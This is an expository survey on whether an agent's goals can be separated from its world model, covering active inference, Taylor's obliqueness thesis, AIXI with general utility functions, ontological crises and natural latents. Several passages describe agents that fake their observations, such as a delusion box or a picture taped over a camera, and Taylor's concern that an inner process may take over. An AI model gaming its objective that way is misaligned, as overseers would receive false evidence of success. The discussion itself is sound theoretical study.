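The neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference seems to leave no split between model and goal. On this theory, an agent has a model that predicts its observations, and it acts to make those observations less surprising. Its preferences are part of the model, as prior expectations. For example, a warm-blooded animal "expects" a body temperature of about 37°C, so being cold is surprising, and the animal can reduce the surprise by finding shelter.

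The fork with the red and blue lights, where red has probability 0.8 on the left and 0.3 on the right, shows how this works. Instead of scoring red at 1 and blue at 0, a designer gives the agent a prior expectation $P$ of seeing red with probability 0.9 and blue with probability 0.1. For each action $a$, the agent compares this with its prediction $Q$ and chooses the action with the smallest mismatch:

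$$\sum_o Q(o\mid a)\,\ln\frac{Q(o\mid a)}{P(o)}$$

The full theory adds a penalty for ambiguous observations, which is zero here because the agent sees the colours clearly. The mismatch is about 0.04 for left and 1.03 for right, so the agent goes left. If the designer swaps the expectations, so that blue has 0.9 and red 0.1, the mismatch becomes 1.36 for left and 0.15 for right, and the agent goes right.

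Changing the agent's goal meant changing only $P$, and the predictions in $Q$ stayed the same. This suggests the best reply to the claim that active inference abolishes the split between goals and world model. The designer can specify preferred outcomes much as she could specify a utility function. Silver and colleagues object that minimising surprise does not produce an intelligence that people can direct towards many different goals. That is a good objection to an agent without such preferences, but it is weaker when the designer can choose $P$.

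Active inference still differs in substance from reward maximisation. An agent with the first set of expectations would prefer a path that leads to red 80% of the time to one that always leads to red, because the certain path has the larger mismatch, about 0.11. A reward maximiser would take the certain path. The formula favours paths whose outcomes match the agent's preferred pattern, which includes some blue.

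The split between goals and world model would disappear if a single set of expectations served as both. But then an animal that spent a long winter in the cold would learn to expect cold and have no reason to look for warmth. Active-inference models commonly avoid this by storing preferred outcomes separately from the probabilities that describe how the world changes, which restores the distinction within the model.

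### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, argues that agents do not divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay independent of it. She rejects both "strong orthogonality", the claim that combining intelligence with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond computing how to pursue the goal, and "diagonality", the claim that goals converge to a single point as intelligence grows. She thinks that becoming more intelligent tends to change an agent's values without making all agents agree.

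One of her arguments starts from the premise that no real agent has enough computing power to work out all the consequences of its preferences, so less intelligent agents tend to have inconsistent ones. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up where it started, and a more intelligent agent would notice this. A defender of orthogonality can say that consistency concerns only the form of a goal, since maximising paperclips and maximising staples are equally consistent. But to escape the cycle, the agent has to give up at least one of its three preferences, which changes what it wants.

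Taylor bases another argument on logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. If some of those statements are about what is valuable, the algorithm's judgements of value will also shift as it runs. For statements that nobody can prove or disprove, different versions of the algorithm could reach different answers. So its values seem neither to stay fixed nor to converge on one goal. Taylor also doubts that human brains contain a separate part for values that language and reflection don't affect. In a comment, she adds that animals that can't do mathematics won't value mathematical beauty.

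Her argument from "belief/value duality" applies most directly to changing the goal of a finished system. Suppose one agent gives rain a probability of 1/2. Its twin gives rain a probability of 2/3 but cares half as much about anything that happens in the rain. The higher probability and the reduced concern cancel out, so the two agents always make the same choices.

Now an engineer gives both agents the same new goal, under which carrying an umbrella gains 2 if it rains and loses 3 if it doesn't. For the first agent, the expected value of carrying it is $\tfrac12\times2-\tfrac12\times3=-0.5$, so it leaves the umbrella at home. For the twin, it is $\tfrac23\times2-\tfrac13\times3\approx0.33$, so it takes the umbrella. The engineer could not have predicted this difference from the agents' behaviour under their old goals, because that behaviour alone doesn't show which part of it came from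 the model. She would need to know this to replace a goal reliably. She might find out by asking the agents for forecasts or, if they store probabilities in a form she can read, by looking inside them. Taylor considers duality weaker evidence than her argument about inconsistent preferences.

Taylor suggests that if strong orthogonality held, the length of an agent's code would be roughly the length of the code for its intelligence plus the length of the code for its goal. Goals that reuse concepts the agent already has would need less code than this, so some combinations of intelligence and goal are more natural than others. This seems right, but it shows only that some goals need less additional code. If someone could write a capable planner that took any goal as an input, no goal would need more code than the planner plus a full description of the goal. Taylor doubts that such a planner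 would stay in control of itself. She argues that when designers separate beliefs from values in a simple way and then add a great deal of computing power, some process inside the system tends to take over and pursue its own aims. Her evidence comes mostly from problems that theorists have found in hypothetical designs, so it is a reason for caution about large systems rather than a demonstration.

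The best reply to Taylor is that the original orthogonality thesis never required a clean division. A comment on the forum post *Orthogonality is expensive* describes the thesis as the claim that for any goal, some possible machine would try to achieve it. One of Taylor's commenters similarly argues that arbitrarily intelligent agents could acquire any coherent goal framed in realistic terms through some path of learning. Taylor casts some doubt on this weaker thesis, but she accepts that agents resembling paperclip maximisers seem possible. Her arguments are much stronger against the idea that an agent could keep the same goal as its intelligence grew, or that an engineer could exchange goals without changing anything else.

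How damaging they are depends on how far values shift as intelligence grows, which nobody has measured. On a scale where 90 degrees means full independence, Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are about 3 degrees apart, and a commenter guesses 60. Taylor admits that it is unclear what her number measures.

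## Which goals an ideal agent can compute or pursue

Taylor's doubts concern agents that lack the computing power to work out what follows from their preferences. AIXI has no such limit, so any trouble it has with a goal must have another cause. Theorists have studied whether a best way to pursue a given goal exists, and how closely an ordinary computer could approximate it. Both answers depend on the goal, even when the world model is fixed.

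### Degrees of computability

A function is *computable* if a program can work out its value for any input, to any precision requested, and then stop.

A function is *lower semicomputable* if a program can produce estimates that never fall and that approach the true value from below. One example is the function that gives 1 for programs that eventually finish and 0 for programs that run forever. To estimate its value for a given program, one can run the program, answer 0 while it is still running, and change the answer to 1 if it finishes. The answer never falls, but while it is 0, nobody can be sure that it will stay 0.

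A function is *limit computable* if its estimates may rise and fall but eventually settle on the true value, again with no sign of when they have settled. AIXI's predictions are limit computable. As a computer runs the programs in the mixture for longer, it finds more that reproduce a given history, so its estimate of that history's probability can only rise. But the probability of the next percept is one such estimate divided by another, so it can rise or fall. For example, 0.2 divided by 0.4 is 0.5. If the second estimate rises to 0.5, the result falls to 0.4. If the first then rises to 0.3, the result rises to 0.6.

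Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be at least limit computable. A programmer can stop a limit-computable procedure at any time and use its current guess. No ordinary computer can approach an ideal that is harder to compute, so such an ideal would be useless for guiding practical research. A stricter reader could reject this standard as too weak. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a review of the predictor behind AIXI, says that if computability is a real requirement, we should conclude that no universal prediction method exists, rather than that one comes close.

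### How closely a computer can approximate AIXI

Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is not computable, whichever universal machine defines it. Suppose a program could compute all of AIXI's actions. Someone could then write an environment that runs this program and gives a reward of 0 until the agent departs from the program's predictions, then 1 at every later step. AIXI's mixture gives this environment some positive weight $w$. If AIXI keeps following the predicted actions, it receives only zeros, and the reward it expects from continuing eventually falls below $w$. Departing would be worth at least $w$, so the program cannot have been computing AIXI's actions.

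Approximations fare better, mainly because they avoid ties. If two actions have different values, good enough estimates will show which is higher. If the values are exactly equal, no finite precision can confirm it. An agent that accepts any action within some small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best doesn't need to know. The table gives the levels that Leike and Hutter establish as sufficient:

| Agent | Exactly the best action | Within $\varepsilon$ of the best |
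|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which never ends | limit computable | computable |
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | one level higher | limit computable |
| AIXI with an unlimited lifetime, counting every reward | one level higher | limit computable |
| AIXI with an unlimited lifetime, counting only rewards in histories that never end | two levels higher | one level higher |

"One level higher" means one level above limit computable. At that level, computing an answer through an endless series of guesses would also require an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program finishes.

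The last two rows differ only in how they define the value of a policy. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which no more percepts ever arrive, and another gives a reward of 0.01, followed by an endless run of zero rewards. Under the original definition, AIXI with an unlimited lifetime ignores rewards in histories that end, so it picks the second action. Under the alternative definition, it counts the reward of 1 and picks the first. Leike and Hutter prefer the alternative because its near-optimal version is limit computable.

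Some other goals don't make an ideal agent harder to compute. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* considers one agent that seeks unpredictable percepts and another that seeks information about its environment. With a finite planning horizon, both have the same levels of computability as AIXI with a fixed lifetime.

### Replacing the reward sum

The variant of AIXI that Wyeth and Hutter define, with a utility function $u$ on histories in place of the reward sum, covers far more goals. It follows the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected utility under the mixture $\xi$:

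$$\arg\max_\pi\int u\;dP_{\xi}^{\pi}$$

The integral averages $u$ over the histories that $\pi$ would produce, weighting each by its probability under the mixture $\xi$. Percepts no longer need to include rewards. This is the closest AIXI comes to freely swappable goals, since a designer can change $u$ without changing $\xi$.

The main condition is that $u$ must be *continuous*, which means that for any history, the difference in utility between the best and worst possible continuations after $n$ steps must shrink to zero as $n$ grows. A discounted sum of rewards meets this condition. For example, if rewards run from 0 to 1 and the weights on successive steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, everything that happens after step 10 can change the total by at most 1/1,024.

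Because an agent has only finitely many possible actions and percepts at each step, for any chosen precision there is a number of steps that fixes a computable utility function's value to that precision for every history. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) uses this property to prove that an agent can learn to pursue any computable objective to within a chosen error. The agent can compute how many steps it needs to consider and ignore everything later.

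Continuity also guarantees that a best policy exists. Some infinite list of policies has values that approach the highest value possible. Because there are only finitely many first actions, infinitely many policies on the list share one. Infinitely many of those also respond in the same way to every possible first percept. Repeating this selection for later steps and combining the shared choices gives a new policy that agrees with better and better policies on the list for more and more steps. If $u$ is continuous, two policies that agree for long enough have almost the same value, so the new policy must reach the highest value.

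### A reward that is always worth waiting for

Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which, without continuity, no policy is best. At each step an agent can wait or act. The first time it acts, at step $t$, it receives a reward of $1-1/t$, and it never receives any other reward. Rewards are not discounted. Acting at step 2 earns 0.5, and acting at step 10 earns 0.9. Whatever step the agent chooses, the next one would be better, but waiting forever earns nothing.

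The utility function here is not continuous. After waiting any number of steps, the agent could still get 0 or a reward as close to 1 as it likes, so the difference between the best and worst continuations never shrinks. The construction in the proof also fails, because the policies "act at step 10", "act at step 100" and "act at step 1,000" agree for longer and longer with "never act", which is the worst policy.

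Discounting solves the problem. If each step multiplies the reward by 0.99, acting at step $t$ earns $0.99^t(1-1/t)$, which is highest at steps 10 and 11, at about 0.81.

Other goals can be sorted in the same way, using a light that may turn green or red:

| Goal | Continuous? | Best policy assured? |
|---|---|---|
| A discounted sum of rewards | yes | yes |
| A green light within 1,000 steps | yes | yes |
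| Never a red light | no | yes |
| A green light eventually | no | no |
| A green light infinitely often | no | no |

For "eventually", suppose the agent may press a button only once, and pressing it at step $t$ turns the light green with probability $1-1/t$. The agent again does better by waiting one more step, so no policy is best. The same is true of "infinitely often" if a successful press instead makes the light flash green forever. Both goals do have a best policy in some environments, such as one where the button always works.

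The goal "never a red light" has a best policy even though it is not continuous. A policy that agrees with a good policy for $n$ steps has the same chance of a red light during those steps. The policy constructed in the proof is therefore no more likely to lead to a red light over any finite period than the best policies allow.

If the goal is for green flashes to occur infinitely often, no finite part of a history counts for or against it. After a million flashes, the question is as open as it was before the first. Wyeth and Hutter note that goals of this type commonly have no optimal policy, and they focus on preferences about what happens at finite times.

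A goal without a best policy can still have very good ones. An agent that acts at step 101 gets within 0.01 of the upper limit on reward, and a designer who wants to get closer can choose a later step. The claim that some capable agent exists for nearly every goal therefore still holds, as long as "capable" doesn't mean "optimal". But the agent has to commit to a step, because if it reconsidered every time and waited whenever waiting was better, it would never act. Armstrong excluded goals too complex for an agent to handle, but goals that require something to happen "eventually" or "infinitely often" are very simple. They are difficult because they place no limit on how far into the future an agent must look.

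### Hypotheses that stop predicting

Wyeth and Hutter's utility function must also score histories that end, because some of the programs in AIXI's mixture output percepts for a while and then stop. No algorithm can identify all such programs in advance, for the same reason that none can tell which programs finish. The mixture therefore leaves some probability unassigned. For example, it might give the next light a probability of 0.5 of being red and 0.3 of being blue, which leaves 0.2. The unassigned amount can depend on the action, so dividing all the probabilities by one number does not remove it, and the designer has to decide how to interpret it.

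Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, after which it receives no percepts and takes no actions. They prove that for an agent that maximises reward, dying is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is always 0, even if nobody writes that 0 into the agent's goal.

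Wyeth and Hutter propose treating the gap as ignorance instead. On this reading, a program that stops producing output has failed to predict what comes next, and the history continues in some unknown way. The mixture then represents a set of probability distributions, each of which fills the gaps differently. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate a policy by its lowest expected utility across the set. A third possibility is Solomonoff's normalisation, which distributes the missing probability in proportion to the remaining predictions. The red and blue lights would then have probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375.

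An environment that Wyeth and Hutter call "perilous" shows how much can depend on this choice. At each step the agent picks action 1, which pays 1, or action 2, which pays 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the percepts before the reward arrives. The weights on successive steps are again 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. An agent that always picks action 1 gets

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots=1$$

An agent that always picks action 2 has a chance of only $2^{-t}$ of still receiving percepts at step $t$. If the end of the percepts means death, the value of its policy is

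$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2\cdot2^{-t}\cdot2^{-t}=2\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\tfrac1{64}+\dots\right)=\tfrac23$$

The cautious policy is therefore better. If the gap instead means ignorance and the agent assumes the worst, it expects a reward of 1 at every step from then on, since the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. The risky policy then guarantees 1 per step and adds an extra 1 for as long as the predictions continue, which makes it worth $1+\tfrac13=\tfrac43$. Under normalisation, the danger has no effect and the risky policy is worth 2. So with the same rewards and mixture, the agent prefers the cautious policy on the first reading and the risky policy on the other two.

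If 0 were a possible reward, the worst continuation would give zero reward, and assuming the worst under ignorance would yield the same value as assuming death, 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two readings always agree when 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative. AIXI's rewards usually lie between 0 and 1, which helps explain why the choice between the readings could go unnoticed.

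Neither reading is fully convincing. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that a program tends to stop producing output when the agent would die. It may stop at a point that has nothing to do with danger, and AIXI might predict the destruction of its own hardware as an endless run of blank camera images. They also admit that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. Some pessimism may be justified because an agent cannot steer outcomes it cannot predict, so those outcomes will probably be worse than the ones it can steer. But this supports expecting a mediocre outcome rather than planning for the worst case. Planning by the lowest expectation does have other uses. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) builds agents on a related principle for small, finite problems where robustness matters.

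Under the death reading, an agent that keeps surviving a dangerous action becomes more confident that the action is safe. Suppose an agent in the perilous environment cannot tell whether action 2 is dangerous or safe, and gives each hypothesis equal weight. Each time it picks action 2 and survives, the odds of danger halve. After ten survivals they are about 1 in 1,000, although the true risk is still 1/2 each time. An agent whose goal leads it always to pick action 1 keeps its original odds. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying falls towards zero along the path it follows, however dangerous the environment is, because the only evidence against safety would be its own death.

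### Reversing the sign of the rewards

If a model's probabilities for the next percept always sum to 1, subtracting 1 from every reward does not change which policy is best. In AIXI, where they can sum to less than 1, the same change can turn death from the worst outcome into the best. Martin and colleagues show that death is the worst possible outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1, because it gives a reward of 0, and the best when they lie between −1 and 0. They prove that an agent that knows its environment and receives only negative rewards will take any action that is certain to end its percepts. A designer might think the two scales describe the same goal.

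Changing the sign of the reward also affects how a computer can approximate the agent. Suppose a computer is estimating the value of an action that may bring a reward of 1 at the next step. After an hour it has found programs that give this reward a total probability of 0.3, and after a day it has found more, which bring the total to 0.45. It then knows that the action is worth at least 0.3, and later at least 0.45. If the reward is −1 instead, it knows that the action is worth at most −0.3, and later at most −0.45. The same model and calculation therefore give lower bounds on the action's value when the reward is positive, but only upper bounds when it is negative.

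Wyeth and Hutter state this as a general result. When rewards are never negative and include 0, and the policy and environment are lower semicomputable, the value of the policy is also lower semicomputable, meaning that a computer can approximate it from below. Reversing the sign of the rewards makes the value approximable from above and typically not from below. With the original rewards, a computer can search through policies and record the highest value it has guaranteed so far, which rises towards the best possible value. After the reversal, its estimate of a policy that looks excellent may keep falling for as long as it runs.

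Both values are limit computable, which is enough for the near-optimal versions of AIXI that Leike and Hutter describe. The stronger property mainly helps prove that AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, converges to the ideal agent.

Treating gaps in the model's predictions as ignorance also removes the asymmetry. If rewards run from −1 to 0, a pessimistic agent counts every unpredicted step as −1, so each new prediction the computer finds can only raise a policy's value. Two goals that use the same model can therefore differ in how a computer can approximate their values, depending partly on how the designer interprets the gaps.

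### Goals about the world outside

These utility functions all score actions and percepts, not external things, so they share the weakness of Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker, which used the delusion box to fake its observations. *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, an earlier attempt to give AIXI other goals, identifies the same problem. Continuity does not prevent it. The goal "clean floors on camera, with later steps counting for less" is continuous, but a picture of a clean floor taped over the lens would satisfy it.

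A designer could try to get round this, much as Hibbard does, by scoring what happens inside each program and averaging the scores using the programs' current weights. The average is still a function of the history, but it is generally only limit computable because the weights are only limit computable, even if each program's score is easy to calculate. It also may not be continuous, since the weights may keep shifting on some histories. Goals about external things may therefore fall outside the class that Wyeth and Hutter's theorems cover, and the designer would still face the separate difficulty of finding the floor in each program.

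### Which wider class of goals is admissible

Wyeth and Hutter say they intend to study utility functions that are harder to compute. Wyeth announced the paper in December 2025 in *AIXI with general utility functions*, where he describes it as an early conference version without complete proofs and says many problems are ready for someone to work on. He does not expect it to be easy to write down a utility function that is both safe and useful, and says the paper does not address this directly.

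Some of the necessary tools have appeared since. In June 2026 Wyeth shared *The arithmetic hierarchy of real functions*, which classifies functions of real numbers by how far they are from being computable. Utilities and expected values are real numbers, so a theory of harder goals needs such a classification. In August Wyeth posted an anytime algorithm for mixing computable measures, which are hypotheses that never stop predicting. A mixture of such hypotheses for interactive environments would have no gap to interpret. His list of posts through mid-August includes no announcement of a fuller version of the paper on utility functions.

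Related work has extended the agent's world model more than the range of goals it can pursue. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends AIXI so that the agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, and therefore treats itself as part of the world.

By Leike and Hutter's standard, a wider class of goals would be admissible if every goal in it had a limit-computable near-optimal policy. Proving this for utilities averaged over the states of programs would extend the theory to goals about external things. A single such goal without a limit-computable near-optimal policy would show that the class is too wide. Either result would also require a justification for treating gaps as death, as ignorance or as something to normalise away, because the perilous environment shows that this choice can reverse which action is best for the same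 goal.

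## Carrying a goal over when the model's concepts change

An agent that learns may have to keep its goal while its world model changes, which is the reverse of swapping goals. This can lead to a problem that Peter de Blanc, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls an *ontological crisis*. The agent's goal refers to states or objects in its old model, and a better model may not contain them.

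His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In its model, temperature depends on how atoms move, so the goal is easy to write down. If the agent adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, it can no longer tell which states its goal favours. It has to settle this before it can plan.

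AIXI avoids the crisis because its goal refers only to its percepts, which stay the same whatever model it uses. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes people want in the world. Hibbard's agent searches its learned model for something that matches a description, so it would have to search again each time it adopted a new model.

### Translating the states

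De Blanc works with models that have finitely many hidden states. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The agent has the same possible actions and observations in both.

His method looks for a map $\phi$ that assigns to each new state a set of probabilities over old states. It also looks for a second map, $\phi^{-1}$, in the other direction, which need not be an exact inverse. With a good pair of maps, either model can stand in for the other. To predict what an action does in the new model, one can translate the new state into old states, apply the old model's prediction and translate the result back. The combined matrix $\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi$ should therefore be close to $T_1^x$. The old model's observations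 should fit as well, so $A_0\phi$ should be close to $A_1$. The same requirements hold in the other direction, and the method minimises the total mismatch:

$$\sum_x\Big[D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi\,T_1^x\phi^{-1})\Big]+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1})$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same formula that active inference uses to compare predictions with preferences, added up over the columns of the matrices. (The printed formula has an extra map in each of the last two terms, which makes the sizes of the matrices clash. De Blanc's description in words gives the terms above.)

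The last step is to combine the old utility function $U$ with the map $\phi$. The new utility function, $U\circ\phi$, gives each new state the average of $U$ over the old states that $\phi$ assigns to it, weighted by probability. If a new state corresponds with probability 0.7 to an old state with utility 1, and with probability 0.3 to one with utility 0, the new state's utility is 0.7.

The method uses only the structure of the two models and ignores any labels on the states. If a building has two rooms that look the same and lead to the same places, swapping them leaves the mismatch unchanged. A goal of being in one of the rooms could therefore become a goal of being in the other.

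### Four cells that turn out to be five

De Blanc tries the method on an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. The agent can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

A program started from random maps and made small changes that reduced the mismatch. In the best result from ten runs, the two ends of the new corridor match the ends of the old one exactly, and the new second and fourth cells match the old second and third. The new middle cell is split almost evenly between the two old inner cells, with a probability of 0.503 for the second and 0.496 for the third. It doesn't resemble either very closely, because an end can be reached in one step from both old inner cells but not from the new middle cell.

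To translate the goal of standing in a particular old cell, one scores each new cell by the probability that it corresponds to that old cell:

| Old goal | 1st cell | 2nd cell | Middle | 4th cell | 5th cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second cell from the left | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Anywhere but the ends | 0 | 1 | 0.999 | 1 | 0 |

De Blanc translates only one goal, "right end", and it carries over exactly. The goal "anywhere but the ends", which adds the scores for the two old inner cells, carries over almost exactly. Both goals concern something the agent can see directly.

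The goal "second cell from the left" carries over less well. In the old corridor, that cell was also the third from the right, but in the new corridor the third from the right is the middle cell. The old utility function specified only which cell was worth 1, not which description the designer had in mind. The map gives the full score to the second cell and about half to the middle one, so the agent will go to the wrong cell if the designer wanted the third from the right.

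Even if she did mean the second cell from the left, the middle cell's half score can change what the agent does. Suppose each move subtracts 0.6 from the agent's score. Moving from the middle cell to the second cell would add only 0.497, so the agent stays. If the middle cell had scored 0, moving would have added 1, and the agent would have moved.

De Blanc notes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true at the ends of the corridor but not in the middle, because four cells cannot represent five positions separately. If the agent is certain that it is in the middle cell, then by De Blanc's published figures the round trip leaves a probability of only 0.276 on that cell and about 0.36 on each of its neighbours.

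He calls the method ad hoc and says it is intractable for large models. The program also found several local optima (pairs of maps that no small change improves), so different runs could give the agent different goals. He leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors change, when the two models use time steps of different lengths, or when their states are continuous. Both corridor models were also handwritten, whereas a learned model may have states that no programmer can read.

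### When a concept must have a counterpart

A better search for maps would not reveal which cell the designer meant. Knowing in advance which concepts are sure to carry over to a new model would help. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about this for two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different hidden variables.

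Suppose two cameras photograph the same lamp, which is red or blue, and each picture also has its own random speckle. Alice's model has a variable $\Lambda$ for the lamp's colour. This variable meets two conditions:

1. *Mediation*: once the colour is known, neither picture carries any further information about the other, so $P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$.
2. *Redundancy*: either picture alone is enough to work out the colour, so $\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$.

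Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a *natural latent*. Bob may use any variable that satisfies mediation. The theorem is that Alice can be sure her variable is a function of his if and only if hers is a natural latent.

Suppose Bob's variable did not determine the colour, leaving red and blue equally likely. The two pictures would then be independent given his variable, by mediation, so their colours would differ half the time. They never differ, so his variable must determine the colour. For the converse, Bob could use either the first picture or the second as his variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's variable can be a function of Bob's variable in both cases only if each picture alone determines it.

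The result also holds approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two majorities nearly always agree, because only a bias very close to one half leaves the outcome in doubt. Given the second batch of flips, the average uncertainty about the first majority is 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a single toss of a fair coin. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. A goal about which side the coin favours would therefore have a close counterpart in a model that tracked the exact bias. There is no such guarantee for a goal about the seventh flip, because its result can't be recovered from the second batch.

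Another example is the temperature of a gas. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and once the temperature is known, distant chunks are roughly independent. This offers some reassurance about de Blanc's classical agent. If the quantum model makes the same predictions about two chunks of gas as the classical model, and has variables that explain what the chunks have in common, then those variables determine the temperature, even though the quantum model contains no classical atoms.

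Wentworth and Lorell point out that natural latents do not always exist. People may care about things that fail the conditions for a natural latent. For example, a woman who wants her grandmother's ring, and not a perfect copy, cares about a difference that might show up in only one place or nowhere.

The theorem also requires the two models to make the same predictions about the observations in question, though their predictions about other observations may differ. The corridor models don't meet this requirement. The old model predicts that an agent that starts at the left end and keeps moving right will see the right end after three moves, while the new one predicts four. Agents usually change models because the new one predicts better, so some differences of this kind are normal.

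A further limit, more important for goals, is that a counterpart can be perfect for prediction and still be a poor target for action. The theorem guarantees that a function from Bob's variable to the lamp's colour exists, but Bob's variable may be just the first picture. An agent that maximised "the lamp is red", as computed from that picture, would have the same reason as Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker to fake what it sees.

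### Models with many concepts

Natural latents deal with one variable at a time. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation covers models with many variables, each of which affects some of the observations. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* illustrates the theory with 36 points on a plane that fall into four clusters, which form two groups. One model might predict each point from all the points before it, while another might have variables for the centre of each cluster and each group.

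Condensation scores these models by comparing, for every possible set of observations, the information in the variables that contribute to the set with the information in the set itself. The model that predicts one point after another does badly on most sets because its variables mix up unrelated points. The model with cluster centres does much better. If two models both score perfectly, each concept in one, together with the broader concepts above it, determines its counterpart in the other. Agreement between natural latents is a special case of this result.

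A perfect score requires being able to work out every variable that affects an observation from that observation alone, which real data will rarely allow. Eisenstat has an approximate version, and *Research directions in condensation* surveys ways of developing the theory. Condensation suggests that a designer should attach goals to concepts that organise the data efficiently, since another efficient model is likely to contain the same concepts.

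*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a simpler kind of translation. Each model describes a course of events $\xi$ by a list of features, $\lambda(\xi)$ in one model and $\hat\lambda(\xi)$ in the other. A *linear ontology translation* is a linear map $\Psi$ such that

$$\Psi(\hat\lambda(\xi))=\lambda(\xi)$$

for every $\xi$. If such a map exists, any goal that is a weighted sum of the first model's features is also a weighted sum of the second's. Suppose a person's model has one feature, mess, and a robot's model has two, dirt and clutter, which add up to mess. A goal that penalises mess by 2 then becomes one that penalises dirt by 2 and clutter by 2. But if the person never thought about clutter as distinct from dirt, she may find on reflection that she minds one much more than the other.

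### How similar learned models are

Whether real models have such counterparts is an empirical question. Many experiments on it respond to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that neural networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, retest the main evidence that vision and language models represent the world in similar ways. They take an image with a caption, find the ten images that a vision model places nearest to the image and the ten captions that a language model places nearest to the caption, and count how many of these belong to the same image-caption pairs. With 1,024 pairs to choose from, the average overlap is 0.135, or a little more than one match in ten. With 15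 million pairs it falls to 0.008, because a larger collection contains closer neighbours and the two models differ in which they place closest. For a photograph of a car, the vision model's nearest image might show a car in the same pose, while the language model's nearest caption might describe the same make of car.

The overlap stays stable as the collection grows if the neighbourhood always covers about 1% of it. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. Longer captions help only up to a point.

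Other researchers read the evidence more favourably. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that correcting for network width and depth removes most of the growth in overall similarity, but agreement about near neighbours remains. Koepke and colleagues reply that those neighbourhoods, too, covered about 1% of the data, so they were coarse. They also find that agreement with vision models levels off for recent language models that do well on reasoning tests. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues find in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) that the trend continues for newer models if the captions are clean and informative. But they agree that an image model and a text model remain much less alike than two models of the same kind.

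An agent's new model will often be of the same kind as its old one, so comparisons within one kind are more relevant to carrying a goal over, and they are encouraging. In the larger collections, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models have overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62. Koepke and colleagues compare how six language models order the items within a single category and find correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

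### Translating between learned representations

Similar models still need a map between them. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, learn a map between models that turn text into embeddings, without seeing the same text embedded by both. They train maps in both directions and require, among other things, that translating an embedding and then translating it back return nearly the original, much as in de Blanc's method. Without this requirement, the translation they tested failed completely. The training is also unstable, so they keep the best of several attempts, as de Blanc did with his ten runs.

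On texts like those used in training, the translated embedding was closest to the correct one, out of 8,192 candidates, 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair of models. On medical records, which were very different from the training texts, the range was 1% to 100%. For one of the worst pairs, the translated embeddings still had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 to the correct ones, where 1 means the same direction, but the correct record ranked only about 1,400th on average. A goal attached to that translation could therefore score high on cosine similarity, the usual measure, and still pick out the wrong thing.

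Jha and colleagues test whether the translations reveal what a text is about, but do not use them to guide actions. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues come closer to carrying a goal over in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (2025). They divide trained game-playing agents into an encoder, which turns images into embeddings, and a controller, which turns embeddings into actions. They then join one agent's encoder to another agent's controller with an affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant. They find the map from pairs of images that show the same situation in each agent's version of the game.

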